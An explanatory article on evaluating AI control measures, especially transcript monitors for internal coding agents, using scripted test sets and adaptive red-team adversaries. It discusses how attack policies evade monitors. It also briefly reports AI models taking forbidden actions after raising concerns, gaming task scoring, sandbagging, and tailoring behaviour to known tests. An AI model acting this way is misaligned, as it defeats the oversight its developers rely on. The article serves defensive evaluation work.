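# Testing AI control measures with scripted cases and with adaptive adversaries

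## What is being tested, and what are the two ways to test it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose the next step. AI companies increasingly rely on agents for internal work, and GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* lists safety research and model training among the examples. An agent doing this work could cause serious damage if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, so the companies put safeguards in place. A developer can test these safeguards in two broad ways. It can run them on a fixed set of cases, or it can have an adversary, often another AI model, keep searching for a case they get wrong.

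An invented company runs a coding agent on its internal systems. An engineer asks the agent to tidy up the configuration of some servers. The agent works for an hour and leaves a transcript, a full record of its reasoning, its commands and the replies it got. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the transcript and flags it if something looks harmful. Human reviewers then decide whether anything in a flagged transcript is wrong and what to do about it. GovAI describes much the same process at the developers of the most advanced models, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a longer version, with several automatic layers before the human response. Because the invented company's monitor reads only finished sessions, a flag can help limit the damage but cannot stop the command that caused it.

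The monitor and the reviewers are both control measures, safeguards meant to limit the harm from an AI agent even if the agent is misaligned. Other control measures include permission rules, which might deny the coding agent access to the payroll database, and sandboxes, sealed-off environments where the agent can work without touching real systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's defences. A misaligned agent has aims or habits from its training that its developers did not intend. This differs from a user talking a well-behaved agent into something bad. Misaligned behaviour does occur in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had observed in the preceding six months.

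### Scoring a monitor

Suppose the monitor gives each transcript a score from 0 to 10 for how harmful it looks. The company then picks a threshold, the score at which a transcript goes to a person. In one month the agent completes 10,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful. With the threshold at 5, the monitor flags 16 of the 20 harmful sessions and 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that it fails to flag, is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless activity that it flags, is 100 out of 9,980, or about 1%. Many papers call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. If the company lowers the threshold to 3, the monitor might catch 18 of the 20 harmful sessions, which halves the miss rate, but also flag 499 harmless ones. The reviewers would then have 517 transcripts to read instead of 116.

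A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. A monitor that flagged everything would miss nothing, but reviewers would still have to check everything. The two rates also have different denominators, since the miss rate is a share of attacks and the false alarm rate is a share of harmless cases. At the threshold of 5, a false alarm rate of only 1% makes 100 of the 116 flags false.

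A large volume of traffic makes this worse. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's account of running its own monitor for five months on tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one per ten thousand sessions, set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. A 1% false alarm rate on the same traffic would have sent hundreds of thousands of transcripts to human reviewers.

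The false alarm rate is fairly easy to estimate from ordinary work, because nearly all of it is harmless. The miss rate is much harder to estimate. The invented company knows about the 16 harmful sessions that its monitor flagged, but it doesn't know that the other four were harmful, because nobody looked at them. OpenAI had a partial check from the interactions that employees reported separately, all of which its monitor had flagged. But employees report only what they happen to notice, and the worrying cases are those that employees would not notice and the monitor would not flag. Testers therefore usually produce harmful attempts on purpose, in a safe environment, so that they know the right answer for each one. This gives a miss rate for those particular attempts, and Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that the rate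 can change a great deal with the choice of attempts.

### Why the test assumes an agent that is trying

To produce such attempts, somebody has to make the agent, or a stand-in for it, set out to do harm, even if the agent has shown no sign of wanting to. The reason is a distinction that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws between a system's capabilities, what it could do, and its propensities, whether it would use those capabilities in ways that undermine human control. Whether the coding agent would ever switch off a security rule that nobody asked it to touch is a question of propensity. Developers study propensity too, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods for it: static evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

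A control evaluation tests whether the control measures would hold if the agent were trying to cause harm. It does not test propensity, which is whether the agent would try. The evaluation assumes harmful intent because a misaligned model may pass every propensity test. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a set of proposals addressed to US defence and intelligence bodies, gives the goal of control measures as reducing the harm when a misaligned model has gone undetected.

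According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable by its developer, but sufficient safety measures might also contain an unaligned one. The paper cautions that measures that contain a weak model may fail against a stronger one, and that researchers disagree about whether any measures could be sufficient for highly capable systems. The result of a control evaluation therefore applies to the particular agent and measures tested, and the company has to reassess control when it replaces either.

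For a while, developers could make an easier argument, that their models were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, made this argument about the models of the time and held that capability tests could demonstrate it. The argument doesn't depend on any monitor working, but the paper warned that it might soon stop applying. For a model capable of severe harm, a developer has to show either that the model is aligned or that the measures around it would prevent that harm.

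Griffin and colleagues drop the word "trying" from the usual framing, which some of their own earlier work also used. They want to know the probability that, if a company deployed a given agent, the monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. This covers agents that do damage because of a mistaken belief as well as agents that plot, so the tester does not have to determine what a model intends. The measurement is no easier, because the evaluation takes place before deployment, when there are no real examples of the behaviour, and the tester still has to make some up.

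### Who plays the adversary

The people or models that make the harmful attempts are called the red team. The name dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later adopted the term for groups that attack an organisation's networks at its request and report what they find.

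AI developers also adopted red teaming, at first mostly to test whether users could get a model to help with something dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents the control evaluation as an extension of red teaming to misalignment, with the model itself as the adversary instead of the user. The red team instructs the model, or trains it further, to try to cause a harmless proxy for some real harm, and then observes how successful the model is.

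In the tests that Griffin and colleagues ran, each case pairs an ordinary request, the main task, with a harmful side task. For the coding agent, the main task might be the server configuration job, and the side task might be to remove a rule that makes staff log in with a second proof of identity. The red team builds an attack policy, a procedure that takes a case and produces a transcript, aiming to complete the side task without being flagged. The monitor reads the transcripts without seeing the red team's instructions and gives each one a severity score. A score below 2 on a transcript with a completed side task counts as a miss.

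*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* gives two conditions for treating a human red team's result as evidence about a real misaligned agent. The red team must have been at least as good at defeating the measures as a misaligned AI could be, and the measures must be likely to work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.

### From scripted to adaptive

How good a red team can be depends partly on what it is allowed to learn during the test. In a scripted test it learns nothing, because the cases are fixed in advance and stay the same however the measure responds. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, built a collection of transcripts called MALT that can be used this way. METR had begun using AI monitors to look for behaviour that might spoil its own evaluation results, but it had no transcripts with known answers on which to check the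 monitors. MALT provides them, with labels that people have reviewed. Some of the transcripts show an agent gaming the scoring of a task or deliberately underperforming. Some of that behaviour arose naturally, and the rest came from prompting. MALT also includes a large group of confirmed harmless runs as a control, so it can be used to measure the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate.

In an adaptive test the adversary learns from the measure's design or its responses and revises its attempts. The difference has three parts: what the adversary knows about the measure, what feedback it gets, and how often it may try again. Each of them can vary by degrees, so scripted and adaptive tests are the ends of a scale. The invented company could test its monitor at several points along it:

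| Test of the company's monitor | What the adversary knows | Feedback | Chances to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stored transcripts, the same every time | Nothing about this monitor | None | None |
| A stored set with new cases each month | Which of last month's cases the monitor missed | Once a month | Twelve a year |
| A human red team with a week to work | The monitor's written instructions | Verdicts on each batch of attempts | A few rounds |
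| An AI adversary running an automatic search | The monitor's written instructions | A score for every attempt | Hundreds or more |

The monthly set belongs in the second row only if its writers look at what the monitor missed last month and design new cases around it. If they simply add incidents that other companies have published, the set is more current, but the test is still scripted because the new cases don't respond to the monitor. The classification doesn't depend on whether the adversary is a person or a machine, since an AI model can write a fixed set of cases and a human red team can adapt over months.

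Griffin and colleagues covered a good part of this range in one study. Their baseline attempts came from two sets of instructions written before they had access to the monitor under test. They then wrote new instructions with access to the monitor's prompt and revised them over two rounds. Their automatic searches received feedback far more often, and one allowed up to 150 proposed changes to each starting transcript. All of the feedback came from substitute monitors. The monitor they wanted to measure was a held-out monitor, meaning they used it only for the final measurement. An adversary in that position adapts to something similar to its target, so it has less information than one that can query the target itself. A reader needs to know which kind of adversary a reported miss rate refers to.

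An adaptive test can later supply the cases for a scripted one, as when a company saves the transcripts its AI adversary found and runs them against next year's monitor. Companies also combine the approaches. OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring system through tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming.

### Four questions about a monitoring system

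A miss rate, from either kind of test, covers one part of what the company needs to know. METR divides the assessment of monitoring into four questions, which Griffin and colleagues repeat before taking up the third in their own experiments:

1. Which agents does the company monitor?
2. Can an agent break the monitoring system?
3. Can an agent do harm without the monitor flagging it?
4. When the monitor does flag harm, will the human reviewers recognise it and act, or can the agent get it past them too?

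## What does a passed scripted test show?

Scripted tests are good at finding faults that make a monitor useless even if it would recognise an attack, such as transcripts that never reach it or alerts that go to an inbox nobody reads. They also give a miss rate and a false alarm rate, but only for the cases in the set.

### Running the test

The invented company has 200 stored transcripts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. Before the test, two engineers write down the correct outcome for each one. In one harmful transcript, an agent removes the rule that makes staff log in with a second proof of identity. The monitor should give this a score of at least 5 and raise an alert, and a reviewer should pass the session to the security team. In one harmless transcript, an agent removes an old firewall rule because an engineer asked it to. That should score below 5 and produce no alert. The set needs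 harmless cases that somewhat resemble the harmful ones, because almost any monitor can tell a deleted security rule from a spelling correction. The engineers have to settle the outcomes beforehand because, after seeing a wrong score, they would be tempted to call the case ambiguous.

The company then feeds the transcripts into the live system at the point where real ones enter. Nothing harmful happens, since the system only receives a record of old commands. The tester follows each case all the way to the reviewer:

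| Link | What the tester checks | Fault that a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Session to log | The whole transcript is in the log | Lost or shortened logs |
| Log to monitor | The monitor returns a score | A monitor that is not running, or does not cover this type of session |
| Score to alert | Scores of 5 and over produce an alert, lower ones do not | A changed threshold |
| Alert to reviewer | The alert appears in the queue of somebody on duty | An alert sent nowhere |
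| Reviewer to action | The reviewer reaches the expected verdict and takes the agreed step | Unclear instructions or too few staff |

If the company tested only the monitor, it would leave most of these links unchecked. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a fault of this kind in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for putting checks around language models. A detector in the toolkit matched a forbidden pattern, but the software never passed the result to the part that blocks output, so the text went through. The detector worked in both the faulty and repaired versions, but only the repaired version blocked the text.

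Liao's method is close to a scripted test. It places a known marker only in the part of the software that changed, then records separately whether the monitor saw the marker and whether the right action followed. Liao confirmed 18 faults this way across 11 groups of projects. Fourteen were at points where the software should have enforced something, for example by blocking an output or pausing for a person. In the five cases that Liao compared with ordinary functional tests, the tests passed despite the fault. Liao searched for these faults among public bug fixes, so it is hard to tell how common they are. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes yielded none.

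The tester also has to know which activity the monitor reads. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, coverage depends on which programming interface a request uses and how it preserves the conversation's context. A company whose agents make requests in several ways would have to test the same case in each of them, because a pass in one is no evidence about the others.

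### Repeating it after every change

Much of the value of a scripted test comes from running it again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of high-value cases, including previously observed failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. The new outputs are compared with the old ones to catch problems such as a weakened refusal or a new error, and they don't have to match word for word.

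Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, points out that providers update hosted models without announcing a new version, so a monitor built on such a model can start to behave differently without the company knowing. Running the tests daily or weekly would cover this better than waiting for a release note. In exploratory tests across several model versions, Chishti also found that testing specific risk areas could reveal regressions that didn't show up in overall scores.

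An overall score can hide a regression even in a small set. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts both before and after an update, but now misses three that it used to catch and catches three that it used to miss. The miss rate is 10% both times. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, which would show the difference. Here that share would be 6 out of 200, or 3%, if the verdicts on the harmless cases stayed the same. Three of the changes are improvements, but somebody should look at all six.

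Changing the agent can also break a monitor that has stayed the same. This is a particular risk with activation monitors, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally instead of the text it writes. OpenAI uses them as the first layer of its internal monitoring. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained such monitors on two open models, froze them, updated the models in up to twelve different ways and measured the monitors' AUROC again. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case it should flag than to a random case it shouldn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

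After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the combinations, depending on the method. About one in seven ended below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable monitor. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, caused a fall that large in only about 1% to 3% of combinations. The two models were fairly small, so the percentages may well differ for the systems that large developers use. In a further experiment, Duan repaired the damage in all 111 combinations that needed it, without any new labelled cases. But a company would only find out that a repair was needed by measuring again.

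### The EICAR file

The antivirus industry has used a very simple scripted case since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file is a line of 68 ordinary characters that only prints a message when run. Most antivirus products treat it as if it were a virus, by agreement. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that this lets people test how their software responds without handling a real virus. Its makers kept the string short and plain so that a helpdesk worker could read it out over the telephone.

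If the software reacts to the test file, the customer knows that it is installed and switched on, but not whether it would detect any real virus. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus testing standards body AMTSO, criticizes the continued use of the file to compare products and suggests that "installation check file" would have been a better name. It quotes a comparison with the red test button on a smoke detector, which checks that the alarm beeps without exposing the detector to smoke.

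The invented company could make its own version of the EICAR file, a transcript containing an agreed phrase that the monitor must always flag, and send it through every hour. Because this case requires no judgement from the monitor, a failure almost certainly means that a connection is broken. When the monitor misses a realistic attack, the cause might be either a broken connection or a poor monitor. A second industry file, CloudCar, narrows the fault down further by testing only the link to a vendor's online service. Each vendor makes its own version, which only that vendor's online service can detect, so the file must produce an alert when the machine is online and must not produce one when it is offline.

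A realistic simulation is harder to get right than either of these. AMTSO describes a commercial virus simulator that produced harmless imitations of viruses, which products had no good reason to detect. Its maker assumed that a product able to detect a real virus should also detect the imitation, and vendors added detection for harmless files to avoid losing marks. A company that fills its test set with sinister-looking transcripts in which nothing harmful happens could similarly push its monitor towards more false alarms.

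### Testing the test set

The 200 transcripts might all pass because the monitor is good or because the set is too easy. Software engineers face the same uncertainty when a program passes its tests. They can measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, but a test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2021) describes mutation analysis, in which a tool puts artificial faults into the program and counts how many the tests detect. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails.

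The invented company could do this to its monitoring system by deleting the sentence about login rules from the monitor's instructions in one copy and raising the alert threshold from 5 to 8 in another. If all 200 cases still give the expected outcome with the threshold at 8, then every harmful case in the set scores 8 or more, and the company should add some borderline cases because it has none. *AgentAssay* (2026) lists the parts of an AI agent that a tester can alter in this way: its prompts, tool settings, model and context.

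Some changes to an agent make no practical difference, and missing those should not count against the tests. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) therefore first runs a targeted case to confirm that the altered agent behaves differently. In its experiments, 87% of the intended faults passed this check, and the rest did not count towards the score.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran 1,084 mutants of ten workflows in which several agents pass work to one another. They built three simple test sets to imitate common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample, and a set that tests whether each agent can do its job. The best of the three caught 72% of the faults that changed how the agents worked together, but only 56% of the faults that let an agent use a forbidden tool. The three sets did worst on mutants that deleted a restriction,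 catching between 19% and 28% of them.

This happens because a test that asks an agent to do its normal job seldom leads it to the forbidden tool, so removing the prohibition usually doesn't change the result. A fourth set included a separate test for every prohibition and caught every fault, but that was almost guaranteed, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only faults that some test of the altered part could reveal. They also wrote the test sets themselves as stand-ins for developers' tests, so real developers may do better or worse. Still, the pattern probably applies to permission rules elsewhere. If the coding agent must not open the payroll database, one of the company's test cases should have it try to do so.

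A mutation score has a limit of its own, since it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of planting.

### From test scores to harm stopped

Suppose that the company's set is now a good one and the monitor flags 99% of the harmful cases in it. The monitor reads 80% of what the agents do, and reviewers act on 90% of its flags. The share of such cases that the company stops is then at most

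0.80 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.713, or about 71%.

Improving the monitor until it flags every case in the set would raise this figure from 71% to 72%. Extending its coverage from 80% to 95% would raise it to about 85%. The 71% is a maximum because some actions will come too late, especially with a monitor that reads only finished sessions, and because the 99% applies only to cases like those in the set. The calculation also assumes that harmful activity is spread evenly over everything the agents do. If all of it happened in the 20% that the monitor doesn't read, the company would stop none of it.

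False alarms need a separate calculation. Suppose a larger company has a million transcripts a day, ten of them harmful. If its monitor detects 90% of harmful transcripts and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it will flag nine of the ten harmful transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged transcripts is harmful. At five minutes each, reviewing a day's flags would take more than 800 hours.

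In general, if a share *p* of transcripts is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A much larger share of flags would be correct on the test set because half of its cases are harmful. The same monitor would produce about 90 correct flags and one false alarm on the 200 transcripts, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Only *p* differs between the two situations. For even half of the flags to be correct in the larger company, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000, which is too low to measure with 100 harmless cases.

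### Setting the threshold

Both calculations assume that the detection rate and the false alarm rate are known, but how far the measured rates can be trusted depends on how the company picked its threshold. If it tries every threshold from 1 to 10 on its 200 transcripts and reports the best result on the same 200, some of its success will be luck, because it chose the threshold to suit those cases. To avoid this, the company can choose the threshold on a separate set of transcripts and fix it before running the test.

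*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor can score well and still fail as an alarm. In one experiment, an agent read text containing a planted malicious instruction, and activation monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. One monitor ranked individual runs well, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then set a threshold using separate cases, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of them. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

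This is possible because AUROC averages over all pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If a handful of harmless cases score above nearly all the harmful ones, AUROC can still be high, but the threshold has to be set above that handful and therefore misses nearly all the harmful cases.

Setting the threshold on separate data does not guarantee the false alarm rate either. Two other monitors in the same experiment had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but reached 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao attributes this to a difference between the cases used to set the threshold and those used to test it. The experiment was small, with 38 harmful cases instead of the 40 Gao had required in advance. In two of Gao's other settings, the best monitors did considerably better, detecting 64% and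 72% at the 5% setting. So activation monitors can work as alarms, but a high AUROC is not enough to show that a particular one does.

The company also has to decide whether to count false alarms per check or per task. A monitor that checks an agent after every command has many chances to interrupt a single harmless task. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Users might tolerate a 5% rate per task, but they will soon ignore a monitor that interrupts two harmless tasks in five.

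### Cases outside the set

If the company does all this properly and passes, it has good evidence that the alarm chain works and that the monitor handles these 200 transcripts, and some evidence about transcripts much like them. If the harmful ones all involve server settings, the company has learned very little about an agent that tampers with research data. Running the test every day doesn't help with this, because the company rechecks the system with the same 100 attacks each time. OpenAI puts its own static evaluations of models under the heading "Measuring known risks", which fairly describes what fixed cases can do.

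*RADE* recommends adding, at each update, a fresh set of cases that differ from the usual ones. This gives some protection if the agents' ordinary work changes. But the new cases are still a guess about what will change, and nobody has chosen them by looking for the monitor's weak points.

A pass means even less if somebody on either side knows the test set. Spycar was a set of harmless programs that imitated spyware, meant to test whether security products could recognise spyware's behaviour. Vendors then wrote detections for those specific programs. According to AMTSO, Spycar had long since stopped being much use for evaluating products, because a product could pass without recognising the behaviour at all. The invented company's engineers could do the same thing unintentionally. For example, they might see that the monitor missed transcript 41 and add a description of that transcript to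 its instructions, after which the monitor makes no mistakes on the next run.

An agent could know the set too, for instance if the transcripts were in its training data. It might then avoid the things the company tests for and do something else, and the monitor would still pass the stored cases. The company has to run a test with an adaptive adversary to find out how far the monitor's results fall against one.

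## How is an AI model used as the adversary, and how do you know it tried hard enough?

The invented company now uses a second AI model, the red-team model, to try to beat its monitor. The red-team model proposes a harmful attempt, receives a score for it, revises it and tries again until the budget runs out. If the monitor still does well at the end, either it is a good monitor or the red-team model was a poor adversary, and the company has to design the test so that it can tell which.

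### Development and measurement

During development, the red-team model attempts harmful side tasks such as removing the login rule. The company checks whether each attempt really did the harm and scores it using only substitute monitors. The red-team model sees both results before it revises the attack policy, and the company saves copies of the policy at several points. During measurement, nobody revises anything. The company runs the saved policies on tasks not used in development, and its real monitor, held out until then, scores the transcripts.

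The company keeps the phases apart because an adversary that revises hundreds of times against one scorer will learn that scorer's quirks and keep some attempts that did well by luck. In two of Griffin and colleagues' searches, the miss rate of a monitor used for feedback was still rising at the end, while the held-out monitor's had levelled off.

Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that direct feedback from the real monitor could produce stronger attempts. If the company later lets its monitor block commands, its agents will be able to tell when they trigger it. The red-team model should then get feedback from the real monitor too, and the company would have to rely on the held-back tasks alone to keep the final measurement fair.

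The company can't rely on the red-team model's own claims of success. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers tests of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In those tests, one model raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. A red-team model could also break the rules of its test to get a good score, so someone has to read a sample of the successes.

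The scorer can also miss a real success. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find security flaws in mobile apps, checked for this by replaying known exploits without an agent. Its automatic checks detected 19 of 24, or 79%. Better checks could detect four of the five they missed. The researchers had found all of these flaws themselves, so the 79% doesn't estimate the share of all flaws that the checks would detect.

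### What the red team may know

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to much more than ciphers. To follow it here, the company would give the red team the monitor's instructions, the name of the model behind it, the alert threshold and the permission rules. It would withhold only what an agent could not learn, such as passwords and which sessions will be picked at random for reviewers to read in full.

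An agent that works on internal systems might well find the monitor's instructions in a shared folder. Even if that is unlikely, a red team has only a few weeks, and without the instructions it would spend much of that time guessing at things the company could tell it. AISI wrote in 2025 that its evaluations had benefited from the access Anthropic and OpenAI gave it, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

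A fully informed red team may do better than any real agent would, so the company can test at two levels of access. If the miss rate is 5% for a red team that knows nothing and 20% for one that has read the instructions, the company is relying heavily on its instructions staying secret.

### People, models or both

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three ways of using models to look for weaknesses. AISI tried them on a copy of its own research platform over two weeks in 2026. In the first, a model reviewed the source code. In the second, a model worked by itself as an agent inside the copy. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

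The code review was the easiest approach to set up, but it took the most work overall. Many of the problems the model reported were overstated or could not be exploited in practice, and engineers spent a lot of time sorting them out. The autonomous agent and the directed model both found a serious misconfiguration that a routine review would probably have missed, and one model found it for under £150. AISI was testing its cloud security, not a monitor for AI agents, but a company that uses a model as its adversary should probably also expect the attempts to cost little and the results to take a lot of staff time to check.

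The best mix of models and human experts may depend on the budget. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) draws curves of performance against spending in which AI agents level off sooner than people, and describes this as accurate for most tasks today. If this holds for red teaming, a model is the better choice for a small budget, and an expert becomes worth adding when the model stops making progress. To compare the two, the company has to convert tokens and salaries to the same unit, such as pounds.

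AISI also found that different models had different strengths, which is a reason to use several dissimilar ones. A second model adds little if it tries the same ideas as the first. *CART* (2026), a system for adaptive testing of language models, records whether each attempt was a stored case submitted unchanged, a variation on a stored case, or generated without one. The company could keep similar records for each of its red-team models to see how much of the work was new.

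### Budget, effort curve and stopping rule

Almost any monitor looks good against an adversary with a small enough budget. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, fixed-budget evaluations can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer agents. AISI has also found that raising the compute limit changes how difficult a task agents can solve. These findings come from tests of general and hacking ability, but beating a monitor is also a skill, so they may apply to it too.

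A single miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much effort went into it. The company should report a curve, with effort along the bottom and the held-out monitor's miss rate up the side, which it can draw from the attack policies it saved during development. Here are invented results for two monitors with the same false alarm rate:

| Spent on the red team | Miss rate of monitor A | Miss rate of monitor B |
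|---|---|---|
| £100 | 1% | 4% |
| £1,000 | 3% | 6% |
| £10,000 | 12% | 7% |
| £50,000 | 22% | 8% |

A company that stopped testing at £1,000 would choose monitor A, which is much worse than B against a determined adversary. B's curve is nearly flat by the end, but A's is still rising, and the table doesn't show where it would level off.

The same curve also shows how much effort an adversary needs to reach a given miss rate. Monitor A's miss rate passes 10% somewhere between £1,000 and £10,000, while B's does not pass 10% within the budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise measured the strength of safeguards by the expert effort needed to defeat them, and found a 40-fold difference between two models.

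The effort on the curve should include unsuccessful work. Griffin and colleagues had limited success for several weeks before they found weaknesses in their target. They also needed several attempts at training an adversary, and the published curve comes from the first one that made any progress. Counting only the successful run would make the monitor look easier to beat than it was. A company that gave up after the failed runs would have seen a flat curve near zero and thought the monitor was excellent.

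The company should write down a stopping rule before it starts, because a company that hopes to pass will be tempted to stop after two weeks without a finding, and a red team that wants a finding will be tempted to continue until it has one. For example, the company might spend at least £20,000, then stop once it has spent £5,000 on each of two different red-team models without progress, and stop at £50,000 in any case. If the red team is still improving at £50,000, the company should report that.

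"Progress" in this rule has to mean progress against the substitute monitors. If the team used the held-out monitor's results after every round to decide whether to continue, those results would become another source of feedback.

An AI agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the company also has to decide how many times to run the finished attack policies. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps running a test until the estimate reaches a precision chosen beforehand, or until more runs no longer change the uncertainty. On public benchmarks, this saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a test can be designed to find a single rare success. The company would need that safeguard, since a good monitor should miss very few attacks.

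### Testing the tester

A generous budget doesn't guarantee a competent red team, so the company can test the team by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. The company's engineers create 20 harmless flaws in a copy of the monitoring system, including a logging outage that keeps a server's sessions from the monitor for an hour, a missing permission rule, and an alert queue that nobody on duty reads. The red team knows that there may be planted flaws but not what or where they are. If it finds 14, its find rate is 70%, and the company has some idea of how much weight to give the red team when it finds nothing.

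Mutation analysis uses planted faults to measure a set of tests, but here they measure the people or models doing the testing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used them to measure a set of automatic checks on software. Of 61 planted defects in six classes, the checks missed 14, including all seven tests written to test nothing. After repairs, the checks caught all 14, but the researchers had already seen those defects, so only new ones could show whether the checks had improved more generally. The company likewise needs new flaws for each round, because a red team that remembers the previous round's flaws will score too high.

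A planted flaw also has to be real. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) describes a benchmark for tools that look for security flaws in code. Its makers planted some of the flaws with the help of AI models. They confirmed every flaw with a working demonstration and kept the list from the tools, so a type of flaw that a tool did not report was a genuine miss. However, they did not record which model had planted which flaws. The company should keep those records, because a model might find the flaws it planted easier to spot than those planted by others, and nobody can check this without them.

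Planted flaws can look artificial. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) reproduces the log of an agent that was searching OpenSC, a set of smart-card software, for security bugs. By step 10 of 300, the agent had described extra files that researchers had inserted as artificial and probably planted. By step 15 it had decided to ignore them and look for genuine bugs, although it returned to them later. The find rate will be too low if an agent ignores planted flaws, and too high if it looks for them because they are easier to spot than real ones. To limit both problems, the company can copy flaws from its own past incidents instead of inventing them.

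A total of 14 out of 20 can also hide a weakness in the red team. If it found all ten broken connections but only four of the ten faults in the monitor's instructions, it tests the connections well but not the monitor's judgement. With only 20 flaws, the true find rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The company should also count the reported flaws that don't exist, since a red team that reported everything as a flaw would find all 20.

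Planted flaws can help the company decide whether to pay for a second tester. If the first model found 14 of 20 planted flaws, another copy of it would probably find mostly the same ones. A model from a different developer might find only 12, but if three of those are new, the two models together have found 17 of the 20, or 85%.

### Refusals, weak skills and deliberate underperformance

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a red-team model may refuse during a test. Suppose the company asks for 200 attempts and the model refuses 50 times. The monitor misses 15 of the other 150, a miss rate of 10%. If the company's software counts each refusal as a failed attempt, it will report 15 out of 200, or 7.5%. The true miss rate may be higher than 10%, because a model is likely to refuse most often on the most serious tasks, leaving few or no attempts at those tasks in the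 test. The company should count refusals separately for each task and, where there are many, use a model whose developer has removed the refusals for testing.

A model may also be willing to act as the adversary but not capable enough. In Griffin and colleagues' main setting, the agent completed the side task in 79% and 75% of runs with the two sets of instructions they started from. These averages include one of the six side tasks that the agent almost never completed, so the study gives no miss rate for that task. The agent's underlying model was also less capable than the monitor's, because they needed a model they could train further. They point out that at most leading developers the agent is at least as capable as its monitor, so a real agent there might do better than theirs.

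Griffin and colleagues left failed attempts out of the miss rate, which stops a clumsy adversary from making the monitor look good. But it also gives the red team a reason to fail on purpose whenever it expects the monitor to catch it, because excluding those attempts raises the miss rate. Griffin and colleagues checked for this and found that it had a fairly small effect on their results.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success conclusively shows that a system has an ability, so a test establishes a lower bound on the system's abilities. Each confirmed success by the red-team model against the monitor is therefore solid evidence of a weakness in the monitor, while the model's failures may only reflect a lack of skill or effort.

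The red-team model could also be underperforming strategically in the evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers mentions sandbagging by name (Apollo Research, 2026). A misaligned red-team model would have a motive to sandbag, because the company will repair any weakness it reports. The risk is greatest if the red-team model is the same model as the agent, or a closely related model that might share its aims.

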